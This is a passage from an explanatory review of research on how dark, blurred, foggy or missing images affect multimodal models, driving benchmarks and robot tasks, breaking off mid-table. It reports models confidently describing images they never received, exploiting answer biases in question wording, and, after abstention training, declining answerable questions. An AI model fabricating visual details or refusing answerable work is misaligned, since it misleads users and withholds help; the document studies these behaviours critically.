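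Brightening mainly helps with differences too faint to see on a screen. These hinder a model much less than they hinder a person, because the model receives the pixel values as numbers.

The results of the human test in the revised paper fit this explanation. Park and colleagues darkened the images in OpenEQA, an existing test with open-ended questions about what a camera saw while moving through a building. Between the clean images and darkness level 4, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0 to 66.8, while people's fell from 85.1 to 50.7. Brightening the level 4 images would surely have helped people a great deal, but GPT-4o could have regained at most about 8 points.

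Brightening can also introduce errors. The program has to separate faint details from noise, and it sometimes smooths away the edge of a chair leg or invents a texture. A person looking at the clean, well-lit result may not notice that the edge is gone, but the loss might matter to a model that has to name the closest object. At levels 1 to 3, the models could still use the dark picture, so brightening introduced these errors for very little benefit. At level 5, where even pure white has a pixel value of only 15, the picture was so unlike ordinary photographs that brightening helped despite the errors. This account fits the scores, but the team did not examine the brightened pictures for missing or invented details.

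The effect isn't limited to darkness. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models sometimes answer better when a picture looks worse to people. In that study, running images through restoration programs first recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy and occasionally reduced accuracy further. Developers usually judge these programs by how natural the output looks or how closely it matches a clean photograph. Park and colleagues argue for designing enhancement around the model's task, which would mean judging a program by how many questions the model then answers correctly.

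## How damaged images affect a model's confidence

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when degradation changes many of its answers. Suppose blur changes a model's answers to 40 four-option questions, 10 that it had right and 30 that it had wrong. All 10 right answers become wrong. If the new answers to the other 30 are random picks from the three remaining options, about 10 of them will be right by chance, so accuracy stays about the same.

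A damaged image can also make a model much less confident in its answer without changing the answer. On a multiple-choice question, a multimodal model gives each option a probability and chooses the most probable one. The probability of that option is the model's confidence. If blur lowers the probability of the correct option from 90% to 35% and no other option overtakes it, the answer counts as right both times. The drop in confidence would matter for a robot programmed to act on confident answers and look again after doubtful ones.

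### How Bench-C chose its questions

*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bench-C, a test that measures such changes. It uses about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks, with the images degraded in 19 ways, each at five severities. Fifteen of these corruptions come from ImageNet-C, and the other four are saturation changes, Gaussian blur, speckle noise and spatter.

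They then kept the questions whose answers changed most under degradation. Three small models answered every version, and each question received an inconsistency score:

inconsistency = (1 − sum of squared answer frequencies) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of options. If a model answers A at all five severities, the inconsistency is 0. If it answers A, A, B, B and C on a four-option question, the frequencies are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the inconsistency is (1 − 0.36) / 0.75 = 0.85. Sui and colleagues averaged the inconsistency over the 19 types of degradation and three models, and added a term that favoured varied pictures and wording. They kept 849 questions. Degrading each one in 19 ways at five severities gives 80,655 versions.

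This is a sensible way to compare models, because most of the 4,000 candidates gave nearly the same answers whatever happened to the image. But it makes the average drop a poor estimate of the drop in ordinary use. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 11.5 points on Bench-C. If it had lost nothing on the discarded questions, its drop over the whole pool would have been about

849 / 4,000 × 11.5 = 2.4 points

The real figure is probably somewhere between the two. Bench-C also gives more weight to the more inconsistent questions in its averages, which probably makes the drop look even larger. Some questions may be inconsistent only because the small models rated two options about equally likely on the original image, so any change to it could change the answer.

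Bench-C is a stress test, as Sui and colleagues call it, but spatial reasoning is not its main focus. The largest share of its questions, about 30%, comes from a benchmark of charts, maps and other images full of text. LEGO-Puzzles, its source of spatial puzzles, contributes a small share.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

To capture what accuracy misses, Sui and colleagues calculate two quantities for each question, before and after degradation. The first is the calibration error:

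C = |correct − confidence|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the uncertainty, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

ΔC and ΔS are the changes from the clean image to the degraded one. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines them:

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

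Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first product penalizes overconfidence, when the model becomes more certain while its calibration error grows. The second penalizes hesitation, when the model becomes less certain even though the error shrinks. A score of 0 means no overall change, and negative scores are worse.

In these three invented cases, the right answer is always A:

| | Clean: A / B / C / D | Blurred: A / B / C / D | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
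|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| Stays wrong | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.05 | +0.30 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| Becomes right | 0.35 / 0.45 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.11 | −0.20 |

In the first case, the calibration error rises from 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 to 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, although the answer is still A. In the second, the model's confidence in a wrong answer rises, so the overconfidence penalty subtracts another 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.10. In the third, A becomes the top answer only because B has lost probability, and accuracy improves while the RAS falls.

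The RAS has a serious weakness, which is that it treats an honest loss of confidence as damage. Imagine a model that is right 90% of the time on clean images and 60% of the time on blurred ones, and whose confidence is exactly 90% and 60%. Nobody could ask for better calibration. Yet its average calibration error rises from

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

to

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

which is an increase of 0.30. A second model with the same accuracy that is always 100% confident goes from 0.10 to 0.40, also an increase of 0.30. The honest model even ends up with a slightly lower RAS, because it incurs the hesitation penalty on the questions it had wrong and the other model never does.

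### What happened to the 13 models

The main test covered 13 open models with 6 to 16 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or 2025. Their accuracy on clean images ranged from 35.2% to 66.7%, and degradation lowered it by 4.0 to 11.5 points. Every model had a negative RAS, from −0.059 for mPLUG-Owl3 to −0.129 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A later version of the paper gives slightly different scores in the same order.

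The RAS and the accuracy drop rank models in nearly the same order, so the RAS adds little to the plain drop for choosing between models. The rank correlation is 0.96, and no model moves more than two places. Sui and colleagues stress that the rankings differ. The exceptions are Falcon2-VLM, which had the smallest drop but came third by RAS, and mPLUG-Owl3, which came third by drop and first by RAS.

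One reason is that some models were almost always certain. Gemma 3 answered 42.8% of questions correctly on clean images, and its average calibration error was 0.567. If it had been 100% confident in every answer, the error would have been 0.572. The confidence of a model like this hardly changes with the image, so the RAS mostly measures lost accuracy.

The later version sorts about a million pairs of clean and degraded images by how the model's probabilities changed. In 28% of the pairs, the calibration error grew and the model became less certain. In another 23%, the error grew and the model became more certain. The second group is the dangerous one for a robot because it includes wrong answers that the model became more certain of as the image got worse. The size of this group depends on which questions are in Bench-C, and it would presumably be smaller in an ordinary sample.

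The mildest degradations sometimes raised accuracy. With light spatter on the image, Idefics3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.7%, or about six more correct answers out of 849. Sui and colleagues found a negative RAS for every such gain. They conclude that the gains are accidental and come from unstable predictions rather than better vision.

They are probably right that the gains are accidental, since a difference of six questions is well within chance. The negative RAS is weaker evidence that something inside the model got worse, because mild degradation leaves most answers unchanged, and a model that becomes slightly less sure of its right answers gets a negative score. Some of that drop in confidence may have been appropriate.

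Blur and elastic warping did the most harm as measured by RAS, while brightness changes and fog did little. VLM-RobustBench, which also damages finished pictures, reports a similar ranking.

Commercial systems often don't provide the probabilities they assign to each answer option. Sui and colleagues estimated them by asking the same question many times with random sampling and counting how often each option came back. On 100 questions with one type of degradation, Qwen3-VL-Plus had a RAS of −0.036 using this method and −0.037 using its actual probabilities. GPT-4o scored −0.106 on 100 questions using the sampling method.

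### Small models on small devices

Robots and phones often run compressed models, whose confidence can be even less useful. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits each, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Both models answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a test about everyday pictures, and described 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection.

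On VQAv2, Qwen's average confidence was 99.9% and its accuracy was 55.6%. All 2,000 answers were in the top confidence band, so no threshold could usefully separate right answers from wrong ones. SmolVLM2 was less accurate, at 47.8%, but its confidence varied and gave some indication of which answers were right. Erol measured confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer and notes that very short answers may push this figure towards 100%, but whatever the cause, a robot's software could not rely on it to filter out wrong answers.

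GPT-4o sorted 100 failures per model and dataset into five categories:

| Failure | SmolVLM2, VQAv2 | Qwen, VQAv2 | SmolVLM2, COCO | Qwen, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness: misses a prominent object | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift: right object, wrong description | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias: plausible for such a scene, but not based on the image | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial or counting error | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
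| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

The larger model's extra cases of prior bias fit the idea that a stronger language model fills gaps more fluently. But GPT-4o received only the question, the right answer and the model's answer. Without the image, it could hardly tell whether a model had overlooked an object or never used the image. The categories also overlap, since a wrong spatial relation could count as semantic drift or as a spatial error. These failures all occurred on clean images, so they don't show whether blur makes one kind more common.

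For the blur test, Erol used 100 images that both compressed models had answered correctly. After blurring, each model got 3 wrong, a drop of 3 points (95% interval 0 to 7). Qwen at its normal 16-bit precision stayed at 97%, which is weak evidence that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur, but three images are too few to establish this. The blur was also mild, because the filter covered only 5 × 5 pixels, which cut off the tails and reduced the blur's width from a nominal 2 pixels to about 1.3. Since the compressed models had no wrong answers before blurring, the test could not show whether blur would turn some wrong answers right by chance.

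### Descriptions of images that were never there

Removing the image entirely is the most extreme form of degradation. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them without any picture to commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described details without doubt 90% to 100% of the time.

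GPT-5 classified each response as a "mirage", the study's term, if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The rates therefore depend on how accurately GPT-5 classified the responses, but the published examples are unambiguous.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, but that figure includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images would score 50% by tossing a coin, which is 71% of its normal accuracy. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* therefore went too far in concluding that the image contributed only the remaining 20% to 30%.

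The no-image baseline can depend on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored higher when the image was missing and the prompt didn't mention it than when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Suppose a model scores 60 on clean images and 55 on blurred ones. If its baseline is 40, the relative corruption error is (60 − 55) / (60 − 40) = 25%. If the prompt mentions the missing image and the baseline falls to 35, the error becomes (60 − 55) / (60 − 35) = 20%. Studies should therefore report which prompt they used.

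Asadi and colleagues tested missing images, not degraded ones, but the guesses from near-black pictures in SpaceDG look like a partial case of the same behaviour. A robot can also lose the image entirely if a frame fails to arrive or something covers the lens.

### Teaching a model to decline

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to training. Ordinary training data pair every question with a suitable image and an answer, so they contain no examples of declining to answer. The researchers built a dataset in which each question appears four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. The model should decline to answer in the last three cases.

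Before this training, ten open models answered 45% to 88% of the questions paired with black or wrong images as if the image supported the question. Afterwards, the range was 3% to 18%. GPT-5.5 judged the answers from captions of the images and tended to count more mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

Averaged over four training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images, but only from 38% to 24% on wrong images of the same kind. Training on the suitable images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96% on a smaller development set. Training a model on dark images that always come with a definite answer could have the same effect.

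The training also makes models decline questions they could have answered. Qwen declined 2.6% of suitable images before the training and 14.8% on average after it, with a range of 3.5% to 25% across runs that differed only in their random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44% of suitable images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Instructions alone were no better on the development set, where a prompt telling the untrained Qwen to abstain when necessary cut mirages to 7% but made it decline 38% of suitable images.

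The training covered only black and wrong images, but the model also learned to decline blurred ones. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred suitable images more strongly, the share that one trained version of Qwen declined rose from 29% to 63%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

### How to score an image that doesn't support an answer

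A test that counts only right answers gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model should always guess. A test that penalises wrong answers removes this incentive. It could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −w for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right then gains by answering only if

p > w / (1 + w)

Suppose a model gains one point for a correct answer, loses w points for a wrong one, and scores zero for declining. With w = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with w = 4, when it is more than 80% sure. Suppose also that on 100 dark images, model A answers every question and gets 50 right, while model B declines 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. A has the higher plain accuracy, 50% to 45%, but with w = 1, A scores 50 − 50 = 0 and B scores 45 − 15 = 30. The right value of w depends on how much harm a mistake could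 do, so it should be higher for a robot near a staircase than for one sorting laundry.

The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide which degraded images still support an answer. That is hard to judge by eye, since images that looked almost black still held enough information for DarkIR to recover most of the lost accuracy. An image can also contain the answer when a particular model can't use it, and that model should then decline to answer.

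Black and wrong images need a different scoring rule. A model should get credit only for declining to answer, and a correct guess should score zero. A test should include some of these images, along with the clean version of every degraded image. Testers can use the clean versions to count how many answerable questions a model refuses, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

Confidence needs its own score, and the squared calibration error would be better than the plain error that the RAS uses. If the model that is right 60% of the time on blurred images always reports 60% confidence, its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it always reports 100%, the error rises to 0.40. Under the plain error, reporting 100% gives the lower error, 0.40 compared with 0.48 for reporting 60%.

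A model asked for a distance in a hazy room could also give a range, instead of a single figure or a refusal. A test could give more credit for a narrow range than a wide one, provided the true distance lies inside it. If the range is as wide as one to four metres, a robot using the model can move closer and take another picture.

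## Whether synthetic damage predicts failures of vehicles and robots

A car maker who tests a model in simulated fog wants to know how it will perform in real fog. DarkQA and SpaceDG are of little help, because DarkQA's check against real photographs compared pixels rather than models' answers, and SpaceDG has only indoor scenes. The closest comparison comes from *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), which tested three SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) systems. These systems work out a camera's path from its own video. They are not multimodal models and answer no questions, but they must recognise the same piece of a scene in different frames, as a model must when it has to tell how the camera moved between two views.

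### Losing track and drifting

ORB-SLAM2, the classical system, finds distinctive points such as corners, matches them between frames and calculates the camera's movement from how they shift. When the camera returns to a place it has already seen, the system uses the match to correct the error that has built up since. DPVO and DROID-SLAM use neural networks for the matching. DPVO follows small patches over the most recent stretch of video and doesn't correct the earlier path. DROID-SLAM matches whole pictures and readjusts the entire path, including at places the camera revisits.

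Thomas and colleagues took one drive from KITTI, a standard set of recordings from a car, and degraded its video in three ways, each at five strengths:

- 13 image filters that ignore depth, such as noise, blur, brightness and snow
- seven effects that use depth or other scene structure where it matters, such as fog, rain and low light
- three combinations, in which fog, rain or brightness comes with a change of contrast

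That makes 115 versions of the same drive, all with the same true path.

ORB-SLAM2 often lost track altogether. It returned a usable path in 37 of 63 attempts with the image filters, 15 of 23 with the depth-aware effects and 10 of 15 with the combinations. It never returned one with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or filter snow. The two learned systems returned a path every time, but under the depth-aware effects and combinations the path was often more than 100 metres off. Small errors can grow this large. If a tracker misjudges one turn by 1°, its estimate will be 8.7 metres off to the side (500 × sin 1°) after 500 metres of straight road.

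A car that notices it has lost track of its position can slow down or rely on another sensor. Drift is harder to notice, because a path that is off by 100 metres looks like any other path, just as a model's confident guess from a black picture looks like any other answer. However, the degradation did not cause all of this drift, since DPVO and DROID-SLAM already had median errors of 64.9 and 82.0 metres on KITTI's 11 clean drives, compared with 8.2 metres for ORB-SLAM2.

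### Which simulation picks the right tracker

Which of the two learned systems was more accurate depended on the type of damage. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons with image filters. DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons with depth-aware effects and in 14 of 15 with combinations. An engineer who tested only with image filters would probably choose DPVO, while one who simulated depth would choose DROID-SLAM.

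To see which choice was right, Thomas and colleagues ran both systems on drives from 4Seasons, a collection recorded in different weather and light. The figures show how much smaller DROID-SLAM's error was than DPVO's:

| Simulated condition | DROID-SLAM's lead | Real drive | DROID-SLAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | 17.96 m | Rainy afternoon | 16.40 m |
| Fog with contrast | 2.27 m | Cloudy winter morning | 5.15 m |
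| Brightness with contrast | 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | −10.85 m |

The system that did better in the rain and fog simulations also did better on the real drive, but the one that did better in the lighting simulation did worse on the real drive. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing the brightness of the whole image leaves out sensor noise, automatic exposure, headlights and the blur of long exposures.

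Two matches out of three is weak evidence, because coin tosses would match at least two conditions half the time. DROID-SLAM won in all three simulations, so the matches may show that the simulations predict real performance, or only that DROID-SLAM is better on most real drives. Each real condition is also represented by a single drive on its own route, and the drive compared with simulated fog took place on a cloudy winter morning.

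The lighting result also doesn't fit well with the idea that more realistic damage gives better predictions. DPVO did better than DROID-SLAM in the real evening conditions and under both the plain brightness filter and the plain contrast filter at every strength, but DROID-SLAM did better under the depth-aware low-light effect. The brightness filter may have matched the evening result by luck, since the usual version makes pictures lighter. The study clearly shows that the choice of simulation can change which system performs better, but it doesn't show which simulation better predicts real performance.

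Stronger settings were not always harder either. As simulated rain got heavier, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres, similar to the glass blur result in VLM-RobustBench. Each setting was run only once, so some of this may be chance. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) sets fog in metres of visibility and rain in millimetres per hour instead of using abstract severity levels, so an engineer can compare the settings with weather records from the place where a car will drive.

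### Multimodal models in simulated and real weather

*GRAPE-Bench* allows a similar comparison for 23 open multimodal models. It has 572 real driving clips, nearly all recorded at night or in rain, snow or fog. Each clip has three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty. For one rainy scene, the easiest question is whether the car stopped for a red light, and the hardest is how many vehicles were waiting on the left at the start. The simulated set adds the same four conditions to clips from a different collection, with different questions.

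Some models that led in simulated weather trailed in real weather. The clearest case is Google's open Gemma 4 and Cosmos-Reason2, an NVIDIA model for robots and vehicles. These are their percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of difficulty:

| | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.8 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 73.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 65.2 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 66.1 |
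| **Real** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.6 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 82.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 87.3 |

Gemma's lead of 3 to 7 points over Cosmos-Reason2 became a deficit of 5 to 7 points on the real clips. The simulated weather may not be the cause, because the scenes and questions changed too, and *GRAPE-Bench* attributes the reversals to this broader shift. Cosmos-Reason2 may have trained on more footage like the real clips.

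The reversals are also exceptions. The rank correlation between all 23 models' average scores on the simulated driving clips and their scores on the real ones is 0.87, and no model moves more than six places between the two rankings. Simulated weather is evidently good enough for a first selection of models, but it is less useful for choosing between two models a few points apart.

Even this agreement is weak evidence about robustness. A larger model usually answers more questions correctly in any weather, so the two rankings would agree to some extent even if the simulated rain did not resemble real rain. A stricter test would check whether the models that lose the most accuracy in simulated rain also lose the most in real rain. *GRAPE-Bench* can't support this test because only its simulated clips have matching clean versions.

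*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used only real weather, has the same problem. Its scenes come from K-Radar, a set of drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow recorded with a camera, a laser scanner and radar. The models received data from all three as pictures. About a third of the test is spatial. For example, models must match objects in the camera view to objects on an overhead map. On the spatial part, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 88.0%, GPT-5 61.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 48.9%.

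Yan and colleagues report a clear gap between normal and bad weather, but they break down scores by weather only for questions about how visible an object is to a given sensor. On those questions, only four of the 11 untrained models scored highest in normal weather. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 53.6% in sleet. The higher score doesn't mean that sleet improves the model's perception, because the drives were different and the mix of right answers may have been too. "Partly visible" should be correct more often in bad weather, so a model that tends to choose that option would appear to improve as the weather got worse.

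Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on street scenes with simulated weather and on clean versions of the same scenes. On questions about what is around the car, its accuracy fell from 42.8% on the clean versions to 36.2% in darkness, 40.1% in rain, 41.5% in fog and 41.9% in snow. The drops in rain, fog and snow are small, possibly in part because of where the street scenes came from.

### Driving questions that need no picture

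The street scenes come from DriveBench, a test that Xie, Kong and colleagues built from real street photographs in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025). They simulated 15 kinds of damage to the photographs, including rain, fog, snow, darkness, motion blur and dead cameras, and asked 12 models more than 20,000 questions. The questions cover how nearby objects are moving, where they will go next, what the car should do, and how the car is steering.

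Most scores barely changed. On questions about nearby objects, an automatic grader that also judged the explanations gave GPT-4o 35.4 points out of 100 on clean pictures and 35.3 on damaged ones. The damage was real enough for people, whose score fell from 47.7 to 38.3. Xie and colleagues then replaced the pictures with black ones and looked at plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions about objects, where guessing would give about 33%:

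| | Clean | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 93.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0 | 34.5 |

GPT-4o's visual gain is −0.5 points, so adding rain to the images could not have revealed a weakness in its vision. It can guess from the questions, which identify an object by the camera that filmed it and its position in the picture. A car near the middle of the rear view, for example, is probably going straight ahead. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers, but a model can still use what it knows about traffic to guess.

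Qwen2-VL-72B appears to depend much more on the image, but its score of 23.5% with a black picture is below chance, which suggests that it often gave no valid answer. Its true gain from seeing the image, measured against its best guess, may be closer to 27 points than to 36.5.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones behave similarly. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) describes models that score 76–78% overall using different strategies, some of which rely on strong biases toward certain answers. For example, the right answer to whether a driver should use headlights or slow down at night is usually yes, so a model can learn that rule and do well on night scenes without detecting rain.

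ObsDriveBench may reward a similar habit, because a model can pick the most careful option without seeing the image. Most models chose the right cautious action in poor visibility more than 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 94.7% on this task, but only 52.2% when it had to judge whether a proposed path was safe. Yan and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that models can identify when caution is needed but not where the danger is. They don't report scores without images, which would show how much of the caution comes from the wording.

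### Robot scenes with edited damage

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,183 examples of scenes like those a household robot or robot arm would face. About 4,600 come from existing datasets or newly gathered photographs. The rest are ordinary pictures that an AI image editor made harder, for instance by adding glare or covering a table with clutter. Models must point to an object or a free spot, draw a box around an object, or answer multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of things and what to do next.

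Only the test's lighting group concerns image quality. Its 1,753 examples are wholly or partly too dark or too bright. The test also includes things that are hard to make out even in a perfect photograph, such as a transparent cup or a crowded table.

For the edited pictures, Wu and colleagues compared accuracy before and after the edit:

| Model family | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
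| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 | 15.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

These drops are far larger than those in DriveBench, but they reflect all kinds of edits combined, so the share due to lighting is unknown. Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 scored so low before the edits that their scores had little room to fall.

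Strict scoring may account for part of the drop. In the main results, a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the reference box is at least 95%. If a reference box is 100 pixels wide and high and the model's box is the same size but three pixels too far to the right, the overlap is

(97 × 100) / (103 × 100) = 94%

and the answer is wrong, though a robot hand would hardly miss the cup. Image editors also tend to shift things slightly when they redraw a scene. Annotators reused the old box when the two pictures still lined up and drew a new one otherwise, but an unnoticed shift of three pixels would be enough to fail a perfect answer. SpaceDG's rendered pairs mostly avoid this problem.

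RoboStressBench also has no scores for models tested without the images, and one result suggests that such scores are needed. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 99.8% of the planning questions correctly, whereas the newer Qwen3.6-27B got 68.8% and GPT-5.5 got 57.0%. Perhaps the answer options contain a clue to the correct answer that only some models pick up on.

### From wrong answers to wrong moves

Both Yan et al. and Wu et al. acknowledge that their scores don't measure closed-loop performance, in which a system's actions change what its camera sees next. Other researchers have tested closed-loop performance in simulation, mostly with vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output a robot arm's movements.

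*StableVLA* (2026) includes such results for LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. These are the percentages of tasks completed at the three highest of five severities:

| Tasks | Clean | Fog | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 72.2 | 67.0 / 55.6 / 25.6 | 71.4 / 50.6 / 9.4 | 38.6 / 11.6 / 0.0 |
| Object | 96.0 | 97.8 / 98.6 / 98.6 | 96.6 / 93.0 / 83.0 | 93.0 / 82.2 / 20.2 |
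| Goal | 97.2 | 95.2 / 93.2 / 75.4 | 90.6 / 67.8 / 41.8 | 93.2 / 76.8 / 46.2 |
| Long | 93.2 | 81.2 / 66.8 / 17.8 | 59.2 / 28.8 / 3.4 | 60.2 / 35.4 / 0.4 |

Bad images can make a robot fail at its task. The "spatial" tasks are the most relevant because the robot has to tell identical bowls apart by where they stand. At the middle severity shown, blur cut success on these tasks from 72.2% to 11.6%, but on the "object" tasks only from 96.0% to 82.2%. This fits the idea that blur harms spatial judgement in particular, although the robot was also weaker on the spatial tasks without blur. On CALVIN, another simulated test, none of the listed types of damage changed the score by more than 0.02 from 0.46, its value on clean images.

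In an example from *RobustVLA* (2025), a robot has to put bread on a plate, but motion blur hides the point where the bread touches the plate. The robot can't tell that it has finished and keeps trying to grasp the bread. Blur is only one of many possible causes of failure. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved the camera or changed the robot's starting position, and success fell from 95% to below 30% even though the images were as sharp as before.

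For multimodal models that answer in words, the best evidence on action comes from *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, 11 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, steered a robot through 16 simulated buildings during an evacuation alarm. At each step, the model received a picture, added what it saw to a map and chose a move. At the end, it named the safest room for people to gather in.

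The darkest setting was about 1 lux, slightly darker than in SpaceDG, but the camera turned up its gain, which added noise. The share of objects that came into clear view fell by only 7 points for open models and 12 for commercial ones. But the share of those objects that the models put on the map in the right room fell by 28 and 31 points. The models had the objects in view but failed to record them properly. They can't have forgotten them, because an outside program stored the map. In dense smoke, with 2.5 metres of visibility, the share of objects that came into clear view fell by 25 and 39 points.

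Despite all this, the quality of the final choice, among the rooms a model had entered, did not change significantly. The choice never depended much on sight, so this result does not show that robots can act well without seeing well. A good room was large, easy to reach, not a corridor, and free of hazards such as a stove. Only checking for hazards requires a close look at objects. In normal conditions, the open models made a defensible choice 75% of the time, only nine percentage points more than picking at random among the same rooms would have achieved. When La Malfa and colleagues swapped the names of two rooms and changed nothing else, the open models moved their choice to the room that now had the original choice's name in 33% of runs, compared with 9% when the same question was asked again. Many of the models were judging rooms partly by their labels, just as GPT-4o judged traffic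 by the wording of the question.

Smoke did affect the outcome in another way, by making the models explore less. They reached the building's safest rooms less often, and they couldn't choose rooms they hadn't reached. A test in which the models picked the safest room from pictures of every room would not have revealed this failure.

None of these studies measures question accuracy and task success for the same model on the same damaged images, so it is unknown how many extra failures a ten-point drop in accuracy would cause. The number could be large, because errors add up over a task. If a job needs ten correct judgements in a row, a robot that is right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of its jobs (0.95¹⁰), and one that is right 90% of the time finishes about 35%. But a robot can move closer and look again, which a model answering questions about a fixed picture cannot do. If it does,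 a wrong first answer may delay it by only a few seconds.

Researchers could measure the link directly by asking the model where the target is just before each grasp or turn, then letting the robot carry on. If grasps fail much more often after wrong answers than after right ones, accuracy on these questions is a useful warning sign. To find out whether the wrong answers cause the failures, researchers could repeat the runs in low light while telling the model the correct position in words. If the success rate then rose almost to its level in good light, poor spatial judgement would be the main cause. If it didn't, low light would be disrupting something the questions don't measure, such as fine control of the hand.

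## How much fine-tuning on degraded images adds

Robots will inevitably encounter dark and blurred images, so their makers might train the models on such images first. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two open models this way, and both improved by about 24 points on the degraded images in SpaceDG-Bench. Fine-tuning on clean images produces most of the same gain.

### The training and its headline result

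The method is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on questions paired with correct answers. For each question, the training program computes a loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives the correct answer)

The loss is 1.39 if the model gives the right option a probability of 25%, and 0.22 if it gives it 80%. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Zhou and colleagues trained the model once on each of the 971,090 SpaceDG training questions, in batches of 2,048, which comes to about 474 adjustments. The training set has about 1,660 questions per room, and none of its rooms appear in the test.

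| | Clean | Degraded, average of nine | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 73.2 | 66.1 | 7.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, before | 46.7 | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, after | 70.9 | 65.2 | 5.7 |

After training, both models scored higher on degraded images than Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of the 25 untrained models, did on clean ones (63.1). But their scores on clean images also rose, and neither model's drop from clean to degraded images got smaller, as one would expect if the models had mainly learned to answer this kind of question.

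### What clean images achieve without the damage

To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B again with the same settings but only clean images. They also trained four versions, each without one group of degradations, such as haze and water droplets, and tested each version on the group left out of its training.

| Test images | Untrained | Clean images only | This group left out | All nine |
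|---|---|---|---|---|
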